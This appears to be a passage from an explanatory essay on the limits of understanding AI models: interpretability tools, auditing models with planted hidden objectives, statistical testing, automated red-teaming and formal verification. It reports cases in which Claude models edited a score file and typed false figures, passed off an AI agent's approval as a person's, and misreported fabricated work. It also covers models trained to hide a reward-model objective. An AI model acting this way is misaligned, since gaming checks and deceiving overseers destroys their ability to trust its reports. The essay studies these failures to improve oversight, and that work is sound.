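By July 2026, Anthropic had a much cheaper way to look for unspoken middle steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later on. They calculated how a small change in the activity at a given layer would alter the activity at the last layer, from which the model gets a score for each possible next word. Then they averaged the result over many positions in a thousand texts. The average is a large table of numbers, *J*, named after the mathematical term for such a table, a Jacobian. To read the activity *h* at that layer, they calculate

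word scores = *U* × *J* × *h*

where *U* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activity into word scores. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The words with the highest scores are the ones that this activity would, on average, dispose the model to say. The averaging matters because it filters out effects that occur in only one context. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

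When Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers tried such swaps on 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, and the answer changed to match the new step on 70 per cent of them in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

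About 25 of these word patterns are typically active at once. Together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but they matter more than that share suggests. In one experiment, the researchers split the full pattern for a concept into the small part the lens could read and the much larger remainder. They then used each part separately to try to change which item the model named when asked to think of, say, a sport. The readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

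Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain broadcasts a small amount of information to many specialised processes, and that this information is what a person can report and reason with. They therefore expected routine work to bypass the workspace, and much of it did. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers deleted the model's strongest word patterns across many layers, it got almost no two-step questions right, but it could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

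Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, he distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithms. The lens mostly finds variables. For example, it shows that 21 is present and that 42 comes later, but not how the model doubles a number. Circuit tracing recovered part of an algorithm for addition, but took much more labour.

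The paper reports other limits of the lens. Each pattern corresponds to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so an idea without a one-word name may appear in pieces or not at all. The readout is an unordered list, so if it contained "customer", "lawyer" and "threat", nobody could tell who was threatening whom. The readout is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in later layers some of the words make no sense to the researchers. They also don't know what determines which concepts enter the workspace.

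### Searching for an objective that someone has planted

Regulators would like such tools to reveal whether a model is pursuing something its developer did not intend. Testing whether the tools can do this requires a model with a hidden objective that the testers already know. Marks and colleagues built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a chatbot using a second program, called a reward model, that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing odd biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to cater to those biases and conceal that it was doing so.

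Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. Those three had the model's weights and training data. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the data and tried to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies.

This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears. The successful teams could search training documents that described the biases, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone. They also knew there was something to find. The more useful lesson for a regulator may be about access, since an inspector who can only chat with a model is at a serious disadvantage compared with one who can also see its training data.

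Gurnee and colleagues later tried the J-lens on the same model. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective, or with an older, simpler lens on the model that had it. But the researchers knew which words to look for. Someone who didn't would have seen them in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and would have had to guess that they mattered.

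A larger test, *AuditBench*, followed in 2026. It consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the models do not disclose when asked directly. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts and required no access to the weights. Some tools that had worked well by themselves did not help the agent. Looking inside a model evidently does not guarantee a better investigation, at least when an AI agent has to interpret the results.

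Anthropic has also used the lens on models it was about to release. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false figures. The log already showed the edit, but the readout added some evidence that it was not an innocent mistake.

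The lens gives only words, not sentences, so its output can be ambiguous. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared when Opus 4.6 had a second AI agent approve an action and then treated the approval as if a person had given it. The same words appeared when Opus 4.5 read search results that someone else had fabricated, where they seem to reflect a correct suspicion. An alarm triggered by "fraud" would not distinguish a model that is deceiving someone from one that has noticed deception. Nanda expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses but less good at confirming them, with many false positives.

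### Ninety per cent, or a hundredth of one per cent

In October 2026, researchers disagreed publicly about how much of a model they understand, and their figures differed by a factor of almost 10,000. The dispute began with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish the older view that networks are tangled. He now argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons make sense as they are.

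Cammarata's case starts with InceptionV1, the image model that supplied the classic examples. When researchers first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He attributes most of the mixing that remains to growth during training. For instance, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things, though each step in its development makes sense.

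Cammarata's best-known figures are percentages of "poles", rather than neurons, in Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights are public. A neuron in this kind of model can be active in a positive or a negative direction. Each direction is a pole, and the two may respond to different things. In preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of the neurons they examined, even by their most generous measure.

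He acknowledges that the exact figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. The choice of threshold might change the 90 per cent figure quite a bit, but it could hardly explain the gap between that and 1.7 per cent, so he has probably found something real about the neurons, the tools or both.

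*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that several experts were not persuaded that much had changed. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which develops theoretical methods for understanding models, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the post is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda said that the work is interesting but does not significantly change the big picture.

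Cammarata's percentage and Hilton's measure different things. Cammarata counts the parts that someone can label sensibly, while Hilton judges how much of the parts' combined computation anyone can explain. In the small network that added numbers modulo 113, a correct label for a neuron would be "follows a wave of frequency 14", but a reader with such a label for every neuron would still have to work out that the network adds by rotation.

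Good labels can also add up to a poor account of the whole. If a description of each of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers preserved 95 per cent of what mattered for the model's answers, and the losses multiplied from layer to layer, only about 4 per cent would survive. The 95 per cent is invented, and real errors may not build up this way, but the example shows how both researchers could be roughly right. Nobody has an agreed unit for counting "workings", so Hilton's 0.01 per cent is best read as "almost nothing" rather than as a measurement.

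A follow-up by Goodfire goes slightly beyond labels. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company's researchers removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity in a model, and that its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also automatically generated descriptions that predicted when individual neurons would be active. If relatively few neurons matter at any moment, and their descriptions are accurate, tracing what they do together should become easier. testingthewaters congratulates the researchers but points out that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on one collection of texts might not fit it on very different ones.

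Nanda's verdict seems about right for now. If Cammarata's counts are correct, researchers can study many neurons directly instead of first training an autoencoder to untangle them, which would save a lot of work. They would still have to explain how the neurons combine, which Cammarata agrees is an open question.

### When more than one explanation fits

Even a researcher who can trace every connection in a model may find that the evidence supports several explanations. For example, suppose a light with two switches is on when exactly one of them is up. One explanation is that the circuit checks that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up. Another is that it detects two cases, the left switch alone up and the right switch alone up, and turns the light on in either. Both explanations give the same result for all four positions of the switches.

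Examining a network's internals does not always yield a single explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to search exhaustively. They found many different sub-networks that each reproduced the whole network's behaviour perfectly, and a single sub-network could fit many different logical descriptions. They also started from possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched. Several incompatible algorithms passed this test, even though it included interventions.

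Explanations can still be useful despite this. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might be good enough if it lets people predict and control a network, even if other explanations do too. That is clearly true for the light switch, because there are only four cases and both explanations get all of them right. But researchers can compare explanations of a language model on only a tiny sample of possible inputs. Two explanations of how a model decides to refuse a request could agree on every request anyone has tried and still disagree about a new one.

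An audit that finds nothing wrong may be less reassuring than the method's measured detection rate suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that an auditing method detects nine in ten planted objectives with no false alarms. If it detected accidental objectives equally well, a clean result would lower the chance of a hidden objective from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, which would be valuable. But an objective that arose by accident in ordinary training might leave different traces from a planted one, or none that the method can read. Gurnee and colleagues make this point about their own lens. Well-practised computations can bypass the workspace, so a harmful behaviour that training had reinforced often enough might bypass it too. They therefore do not claim that monitoring the workspace is sufficient.

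Finding the mechanism behind a fault is much stronger evidence than searching for one and finding nothing. If researchers find the pattern that makes a model falsify a score, and the falsification stops when they remove it, they have learned something definite about that case. Interpretability methods are therefore currently better for showing that a model has a particular fault than for certifying that it has none.

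### Google DeepMind's change of course, and a reply

These difficulties have divided the field over what to aim for. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned away from reverse-engineering whole models after disappointing progress. They would instead start from practical safety problems, try the simplest method that might work, and judge it by whether it measurably helped.

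Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders had contributed to the change. Earlier that year, the team had tested whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, and ordinary probes had done better. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. He wanted a portfolio of methods, each adding some confidence that a system was safe.

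Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that full understanding was still worth pursuing and that the field was making more progress towards it than the pessimists acknowledged. A programmer who knows why a program fails can fix the cause, rather than just symptoms that may come back in another form. His evidence included OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, in which the company trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers could then isolate, for example, the few parts a model used to close a quotation in computer code with the same mark, single or double, that had opened it.

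That is a real mechanistic account of a model that its makers designed to be easier to explain. But sparse models take far more computation to train to the same ability, and the tasks researchers have explained this way are very simple. Gao's evidence better supports the view that developers could build more understandable models than the view that anyone will soon understand the ones already in use. Goodfire, an interpretability company, also continues to pursue a precise understanding of how networks process information, though it has a commercial interest in the effort succeeding.

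The two programmes overlap. Anthropic's researchers developed the J-lens while investigating how Claude is organised, and Nanda now wants to use it in audits of Google's model, Gemini. The same research also suggested a way to change a model's conduct. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 on what it should say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its principles, but not on how to behave in the tasks themselves. In tests where an agent had fabricated a software bug and then had to report on its work, the model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers deleted the ethical word patterns that the training had strengthened, the score rose to 0.22. They could not explain how those patterns changed the report, but they knew enough to predict that deleting them would undo most of the improvement.

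A company can use a probe today to catch requests for help with weapons, even without a theory of how the model works. The company would be relying on the probe's past accuracy. If the probe doesn't flag a new kind of request, the company can't tell from that record alone whether the request is harmless or the probe doesn't work on requests of that kind.

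## Knowing what a system will and will not do without knowing how it works

A company that relies on a probe's past accuracy is doing roughly what Schmidt recommended at Stanford, since it knows something about the model's boundaries but little about what happens inside them. How useful that knowledge is depends on exactly what the company claims about the boundaries and how it found out.

### What a functional envelope states

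Aircraft engineers have worked with such boundaries for decades. An airliner's manoeuvring envelope is a region on a chart of airspeed against load factor, which is the lift on the wings divided by the aeroplane's weight. The load factor is 1 in level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. An American rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* (1964), requires the structure to be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor "on and within the boundaries" of the envelope. Engineers must also use the envelope to set the aeroplane's operating limits. A pilot can keep to those limits without knowing how to calculate the stress in a wing.

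Makers of self-driving cars use a similar concept, the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions on place, weather and time of day. A robot taxi's domain might be certain streets in daylight without snow. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the makers must show that the car drives safely in those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human. If they can't show that the car is safe enough, they may have to narrow the conditions.

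A functional envelope for an AI system states the conditions of use, a bound on what the system will do under those conditions, and the confidence that the bound holds. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a language model to answer customers' questions about medicines. One line of its envelope, which does not depend on how the model works, might state with 95 per cent confidence that at most one answer in 10,000 recommends more than the maximum dose on the leaflet. That bound would apply to typed questions in English from the chain's customers, put to a specified version of the model with specified hidden instructions.

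People are most likely to forget the conditions under which a system proved reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included a module from the older Ariane 4 that tried to store a number representing the rocket's horizontal speed in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767. That had been enough on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory and the number was too big. The module's good record on Ariane 4 was not evidence that it would work on Ariane 5.

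The comparison with aircraft makes AI seem more predictable than it is. Engineers can vouch for a whole flight envelope without testing every point in it, because stress in a wing varies in a regular way with speed and load, and they can calculate what happens between the tests. Pilots can rely on that work without understanding the structure themselves. No comparable theory connects one conversation with a language model to another. Conversations can't be described by two variables such as speed and load, and a rewording that looks trivial to a person can change the answer.

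A general-purpose chatbot also has hardly any conditions to state, because the public can type whatever they like into it. *Road Vehicles*, an international standard for describing operational design domains, similarly treats the domain of a fully autonomous car as unlimited, since such a car could drive anywhere. The pharmacy has far less to test if its assistant turns away every question that isn't about medicines.

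### What it can do, what it tends to do and what it can reach

People may use a model's "limits" to mean its abilities, its habits or its access to the world, and the evidence for each is different.

If the pharmacy's model gives one correct recipe for making a poison from products on the shelves, it has that ability. A hundred failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since a cleverer prompt, a search tool or further training might succeed where the testers did not. Anyone who claims that a model lacks an ability must therefore describe how hard they tried to bring it out, a process researchers call elicitation. The effort is worthwhile because a model that lacks the ability can't give the recipe to anyone, including people who want it.

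A model may be able to recommend an overdose but almost never do it. To measure how often it does, the chain has to ask the model realistic questions and count the bad answers. The result applies only to the kind of questions asked, so a rate measured on questions from worried parents does not apply to a teenager who is trying to trick the assistant. Even if the model gives no bad answers to either group, that is no evidence that it is unable to recommend an overdose.

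Finally, the model's surroundings limit what it can affect. If the assistant has no connection to the dispensing system, it can't alter a prescription, although a tired pharmacist might still act on what it writes. An engineer can check for a connection by inspecting accounts, permissions and network links. These are ordinary software, so she doesn't need to understand the model's weights, as long as the barriers have no flaw that the model could find.

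### The case for trusting an opaque process

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give the fullest defence of relying on computations that nobody can follow, a view they call computational reliabilism in *Grounds for trust*. They argue that a person is justified in believing a result because it came from a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to lead people to true beliefs rather than false ones. They borrow an example from Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism. A good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck.

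Ordinary reliabilism stops there, and doesn't ask whether the person has any reason to think the process reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask, and name four places to look for reasons:

- Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis looks at whether differently built models agree, as when researchers ran two quite different simulations of an epidemic in Italy side by side.
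- A history of use shows where the method has succeeded and failed.
- Experts can judge whether the results make sense, though Durán and Formanek consider this weak support by itself.

Each of these methods needs to be reliable too. A simulation that depends on random numbers is no more reliable than the program that generates them, and someone must have checked that program. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of checks ends.

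*Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the view to algorithms more generally and adds that reliability is more than a track record. It adopts the philosopher William Alston's idea that a reliable instrument would usually do well "over an appropriate range of cases if and when they occur". The difficulty is mostly in deciding which cases are appropriate. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a hospital that trains a network to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of healthy patients come from one public collection and those of infected patients from another. The collections differ in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, and the network learns to use these differences to classify the images. It does excellently on test images from the same collections, but less well on images from elsewhere.

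A high success rate may also mean very little. Vandenburgh points out that if 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever reports it will nearly always be right, even if its answers have no connection with who is ill. He concludes that we should trust a model only when we can *know* that its outputs are correct, which requires that it use the right features and that it would still have worked in slightly different circumstances. Alvarado (2024) similarly argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that nobody can determine whether a computational tool is reliable without considering its internal features.

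These are good reasons to want to look inside the network. But the hospital could also have caught the problem by testing the network on X-rays from its own machines, and caught the useless detector by counting the sick patients it missed. In both examples, someone had to demonstrate that the system was reliable for the case at hand, with the right patients and the right kind of error. Interpretability helps by suggesting where a good record might stop applying, which is usually the hardest thing to guess from the record.

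Whether beliefs based on a system's output are reliable depends partly on who is using it. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Michael W. Schmidt and Heinrich Blatt (2026) describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take the label as beyond doubt, while an operator who knows the software's weaknesses looks again. Both see the same output, but only the operator is forming beliefs reliably. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the more harm an error could do, the more reliable the process must be, and that most users and members of the public can't judge whether a process is reliable enough and have to depend on certification.

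Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, thinks that an accurate success rate can still mislead. He would stop calling a face-recognition system reliable if it once identified an innocent person as the suspect, even if that mistake barely changed its high success rate. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the checks behind the claim of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. On Ariane 5, for instance, formal verification of the old module would have revealed the fault.

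In practice, giving each kind of error its own bound can largely reconcile the two. The pharmacy might tolerate one wrong answer in a thousand about opening hours, but no more than one answer in ten million that recommends a fatal dose. It then needs evidence that fatal recommendations are that rare.

### What ten thousand clean tests show

The simplest evidence is a sample. The chain draws questions at random from those its customers ask, runs them through the model and has pharmacists check the answers. Suppose that they check *n* answers and find no dangerous ones. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, and the trials are independent, each answer is safe with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of a completely clean run is

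(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The chain wants to rule out any *p* that would have made a clean run very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance of less than 5 per cent, so the borderline value of *p* satisfies

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore

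*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 tests with no dangerous answers, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were that high, a pharmacy that answers 1,000 questions a day would give a dangerous answer every three or four days on average, and a model that answers 100 million questions a day would give about 30,000 dangerous answers daily.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 100 million uses |
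|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate could be lower than the bound, or even zero. But to support a claim of no more than one failure a day, the system would have to pass as many test questions as the public asks in three days. The rule assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones and that the checkers catch every dangerous answer. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

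In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait over a million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

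Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers had removed six bugs from a program. The programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would have been so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

They did find an exception for systems that seldom receive inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a program handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to about 16 months. Developers can similarly speed up the testing of language models by running thousands of copies at once, which makes hundreds of millions of tests expensive but possible. No team of pharmacists could read 300 million answers, though, so another model would have to do most of the grading, and someone would need to measure how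 often that model makes mistakes.

### Forecasting from near misses

The 3/*n* rule ignores useful information because it treats every safe answer alike. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this probability by repeating the request many times, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. A request with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand will usually pass a single test, but it is a million times as likely to produce the behaviour on each attempt as a request with a probability of one in a billion.

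Jones and colleagues found that the worst requests get worse in a fairly regular way as the number of requests grows. Let *p*<sub>*n*</sub> be the elicitation probability that about one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Their method assumes that for large *n*

log(1/*p*<sub>*n*</sub>) = *c*/*n*<sup>*k*</sup>

where *c* and *k* are constants that the testers fit to the ten most dangerous requests in their sample.

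For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in 10<sup>6</sup> chance of drawing out a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10<sup>4</sup> chance. The exponent fell by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of requests rose tenfold. According to the formula, it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 at 10,000 requests and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore draw out a dangerous answer about one time in 60, although no request the testers tried had a better chance than one in 10,000.

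The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, the figure was 72 per cent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the worse mistake for safety. A simpler statistical method, which fitted a curve to all the requests rather than to the worst ones, forecast too low 72 per cent of the time.

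They also forecast how often assistants given various instructions would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. These forecasts were also fairly accurate, but the tests were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently on open-ended tasks.

Risk can add up across many requests even when each one is unlikely to succeed. If each of 500,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>500,000</sup>, which is over 99 per cent. A developer who looked only for prompts that reliably break the model would miss this risk.

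A forecast that is within a factor of ten is much better than none, and a developer could use it to fix a weakness before release. But it relies on the assumption that the trend continues, so it lacks the guarantee of the 3/*n* rule. Jones and colleagues checked the trend over a range of at most a factor of 1,000. They also assumed that requests after release would be of the same kind as those in the test, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may send different ones.

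### Paying AI systems to attack AI systems

Testers often choose inputs deliberately rather than at random because attackers do. Schmidt expected this kind of testing to become a business, with AI systems replacing the human "red teams" that companies hire to break their products. In the transcript from Scraps from the Loft, he tells a student that better tests, "and eventually adversarial tests", will keep AI systems "within a box".

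Much of what he described exists. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind had one language model write questions for a chatbot, which gave tens of thousands of offensive replies. By 2025, start-ups such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs were selling automated attacks on other companies' models. In *AuditBench*, the 2026 test of models with planted behaviours, an AI agent investigated the models. The requests in the forecasting study came from a version of Claude that its developer had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to decide whether an attacker with a fixed budget should buy many attempts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the option that was more often better. Where the options differed by more than a factor of a hundred,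 the forecast was right 79 per cent of the time.

In an afternoon, a search can find a failure that random sampling would not hit in years. It gives the developer an actual example to study and repair, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the searcher picked the inputs for being unusual. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

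When a search finds no weaknesses, it may mean only that the searchers were not very good. One way to find out is to have two teams search independently and compare their lists. If one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second team has found half of what the first team found. If it finds about half of all weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 different ones, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. For AI models the estimate is probably too low, since both teams will tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the same difficult ones, but it is more useful than reporting only how much effort the teams made.

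Schmidt's "core problem" was that a model may contain dangerous knowledge that nobody thinks to ask about. AI attackers help only partly. They can try far more questions than people can, including ones no chemist would think of, but they must also recognise when they have succeeded. If the model describes a new poison, people and other models may be unable to tell from the text whether it would work, and someone might have to test it in a laboratory. Automated attacks therefore work best when success is easy to check, such as when the aim is to make an assistant reveal a password or send money to the wrong account.

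### Proving a bound

A proof could cover every input, including those nobody would think to try. The algebra on the lender's network was a small proof of this kind. It showed that one neuron or the other always outputs zero, and that in either case the score is the gap between the two numbers. So the lender can be certain, as he could not be from any sample of applicants, that the network will never refuse an applicant whose two numbers differ by three years or less.

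Programs that verify neural networks work in much the same way. The user specifies a range of inputs and a bound on the output, and the program tries to prove that no input in the range breaks the bound, or to find one that does. Each neuron of this type is either off or passes on its sum, and once the program has fixed which neurons are off, the rest is simple arithmetic. Two neurons have at most four combinations of these states, but 300 neurons have up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Verification programs work by finding ways to rule out most of these combinations together.

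In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved how networks of 300 neurons that advise pilots on avoiding collisions would behave in certain situations. For example, they proved that one network would always advise a strong right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of speed and distance. Later programs have proved narrower claims about image classifiers with millions of weights. Typically they prove local robustness, which means that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular picture will change its label, so each picture needs a separate proof.

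Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. That means two things. If someone produces an input that breaks the bound, it is easy to confirm. And any other problem whose solutions are easy to confirm can be translated into a question about a neural network. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single neuron is enough to compute

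1 − max(0, 1 − (*x* + *y* + (1 − *z*)))

which equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Add up the results for all the conditions and ask whether the total can ever reach the number of conditions. (A few extra neurons make sure that every input is exactly 0 or 1.) A program that could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and every other NP problem, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible, though nobody has proved it.

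Until recently, people often went further and concluded from the Exponential Time Hypothesis that verification must take exponential time in the worst case. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT takes exponential time, and OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. NP-completeness still gives good reason to doubt that any method is fast on all networks, but it no longer supports a claim about exactly how slow the hard cases must be. It also never showed that a particular network is hard to verify. The lender's network was easy to verify because it had a simple rule that someone had found.

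A proof about a language model needs an exact statement of what to prove, which a faster program would not supply. "Never recommends more than 4,000 milligrams a day" is close to exact, although an answer could suggest such a dose indirectly in many ways. Nobody has defined, in terms of inputs and outputs, what counts as helping someone build a weapon.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

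In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing how a network works makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs. There are only 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so one way to prove a network's accuracy is to try them all.

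The researchers then worked out the mechanism. A network of this kind divides its attention among its inputs, and these networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. They then copied the number that received the most attention, which was usually the largest. This account let the researchers write proofs that skipped most of the work. For instance, they showed that a network that handles certain simple sequences correctly must also handle related sequences with a greater variety of numbers correctly. They assumed that anything their account did not explain was as harmful as possible.

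| What the proof uses | Approximate arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism; tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding made the proofs millions of times shorter, but the shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, even though the networks were no less accurate. The explanations left out small effects, and the proofs had to assume that these all combined to cause mistakes. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. An explanation that leaves out something important will yield a weak guarantee, so the method is a useful test of explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using it this way.

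This kind of proof needs more work before it can establish safety. Testing 10,000 random inputs would be enough to show that one of these networks is about 99.9 per cent accurate. Proof should be most useful for rare failures, which sampling misses, but a proven minimum accuracy of 95.3 per cent leaves almost 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong. These networks had a single layer, while a frontier model has dozens, and the problem would get worse in larger models. When the researchers simplified several parts of a network separately, the worst possible combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

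Proofs about ordinary software have progressed much faster. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One result is that certain programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The parts of this code have stated purposes, and "no memory error" has an exact meaning. These proofs are not evidence that anyone can prove comparable things about Claude.

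Proofs could still help limit what a model can affect, because the software around a model is ordinary code. For example, a short program might sit between a pharmacy's AI assistant and the dispensing system, and forward a change to a prescription only after a pharmacist has approved it. Engineers could prove that this program never forwards an unapproved change, whatever text the model produces. They would still have to trust the hardware and make sure that no other route led to the dispensing system.

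## Why tested limits may fail to hold

Developers can seldom prove a limit on what a language model will do. Instead, they test the model and expect it to behave the same way in use. This expectation is reasonable only if the test questions resemble the ones people will ask, the testers brought out the model's full abilities, the model does not act differently because it is being tested, and nothing important changes afterwards. Researchers have found exceptions to each of these assumptions.

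### A champion that loses to a poor player

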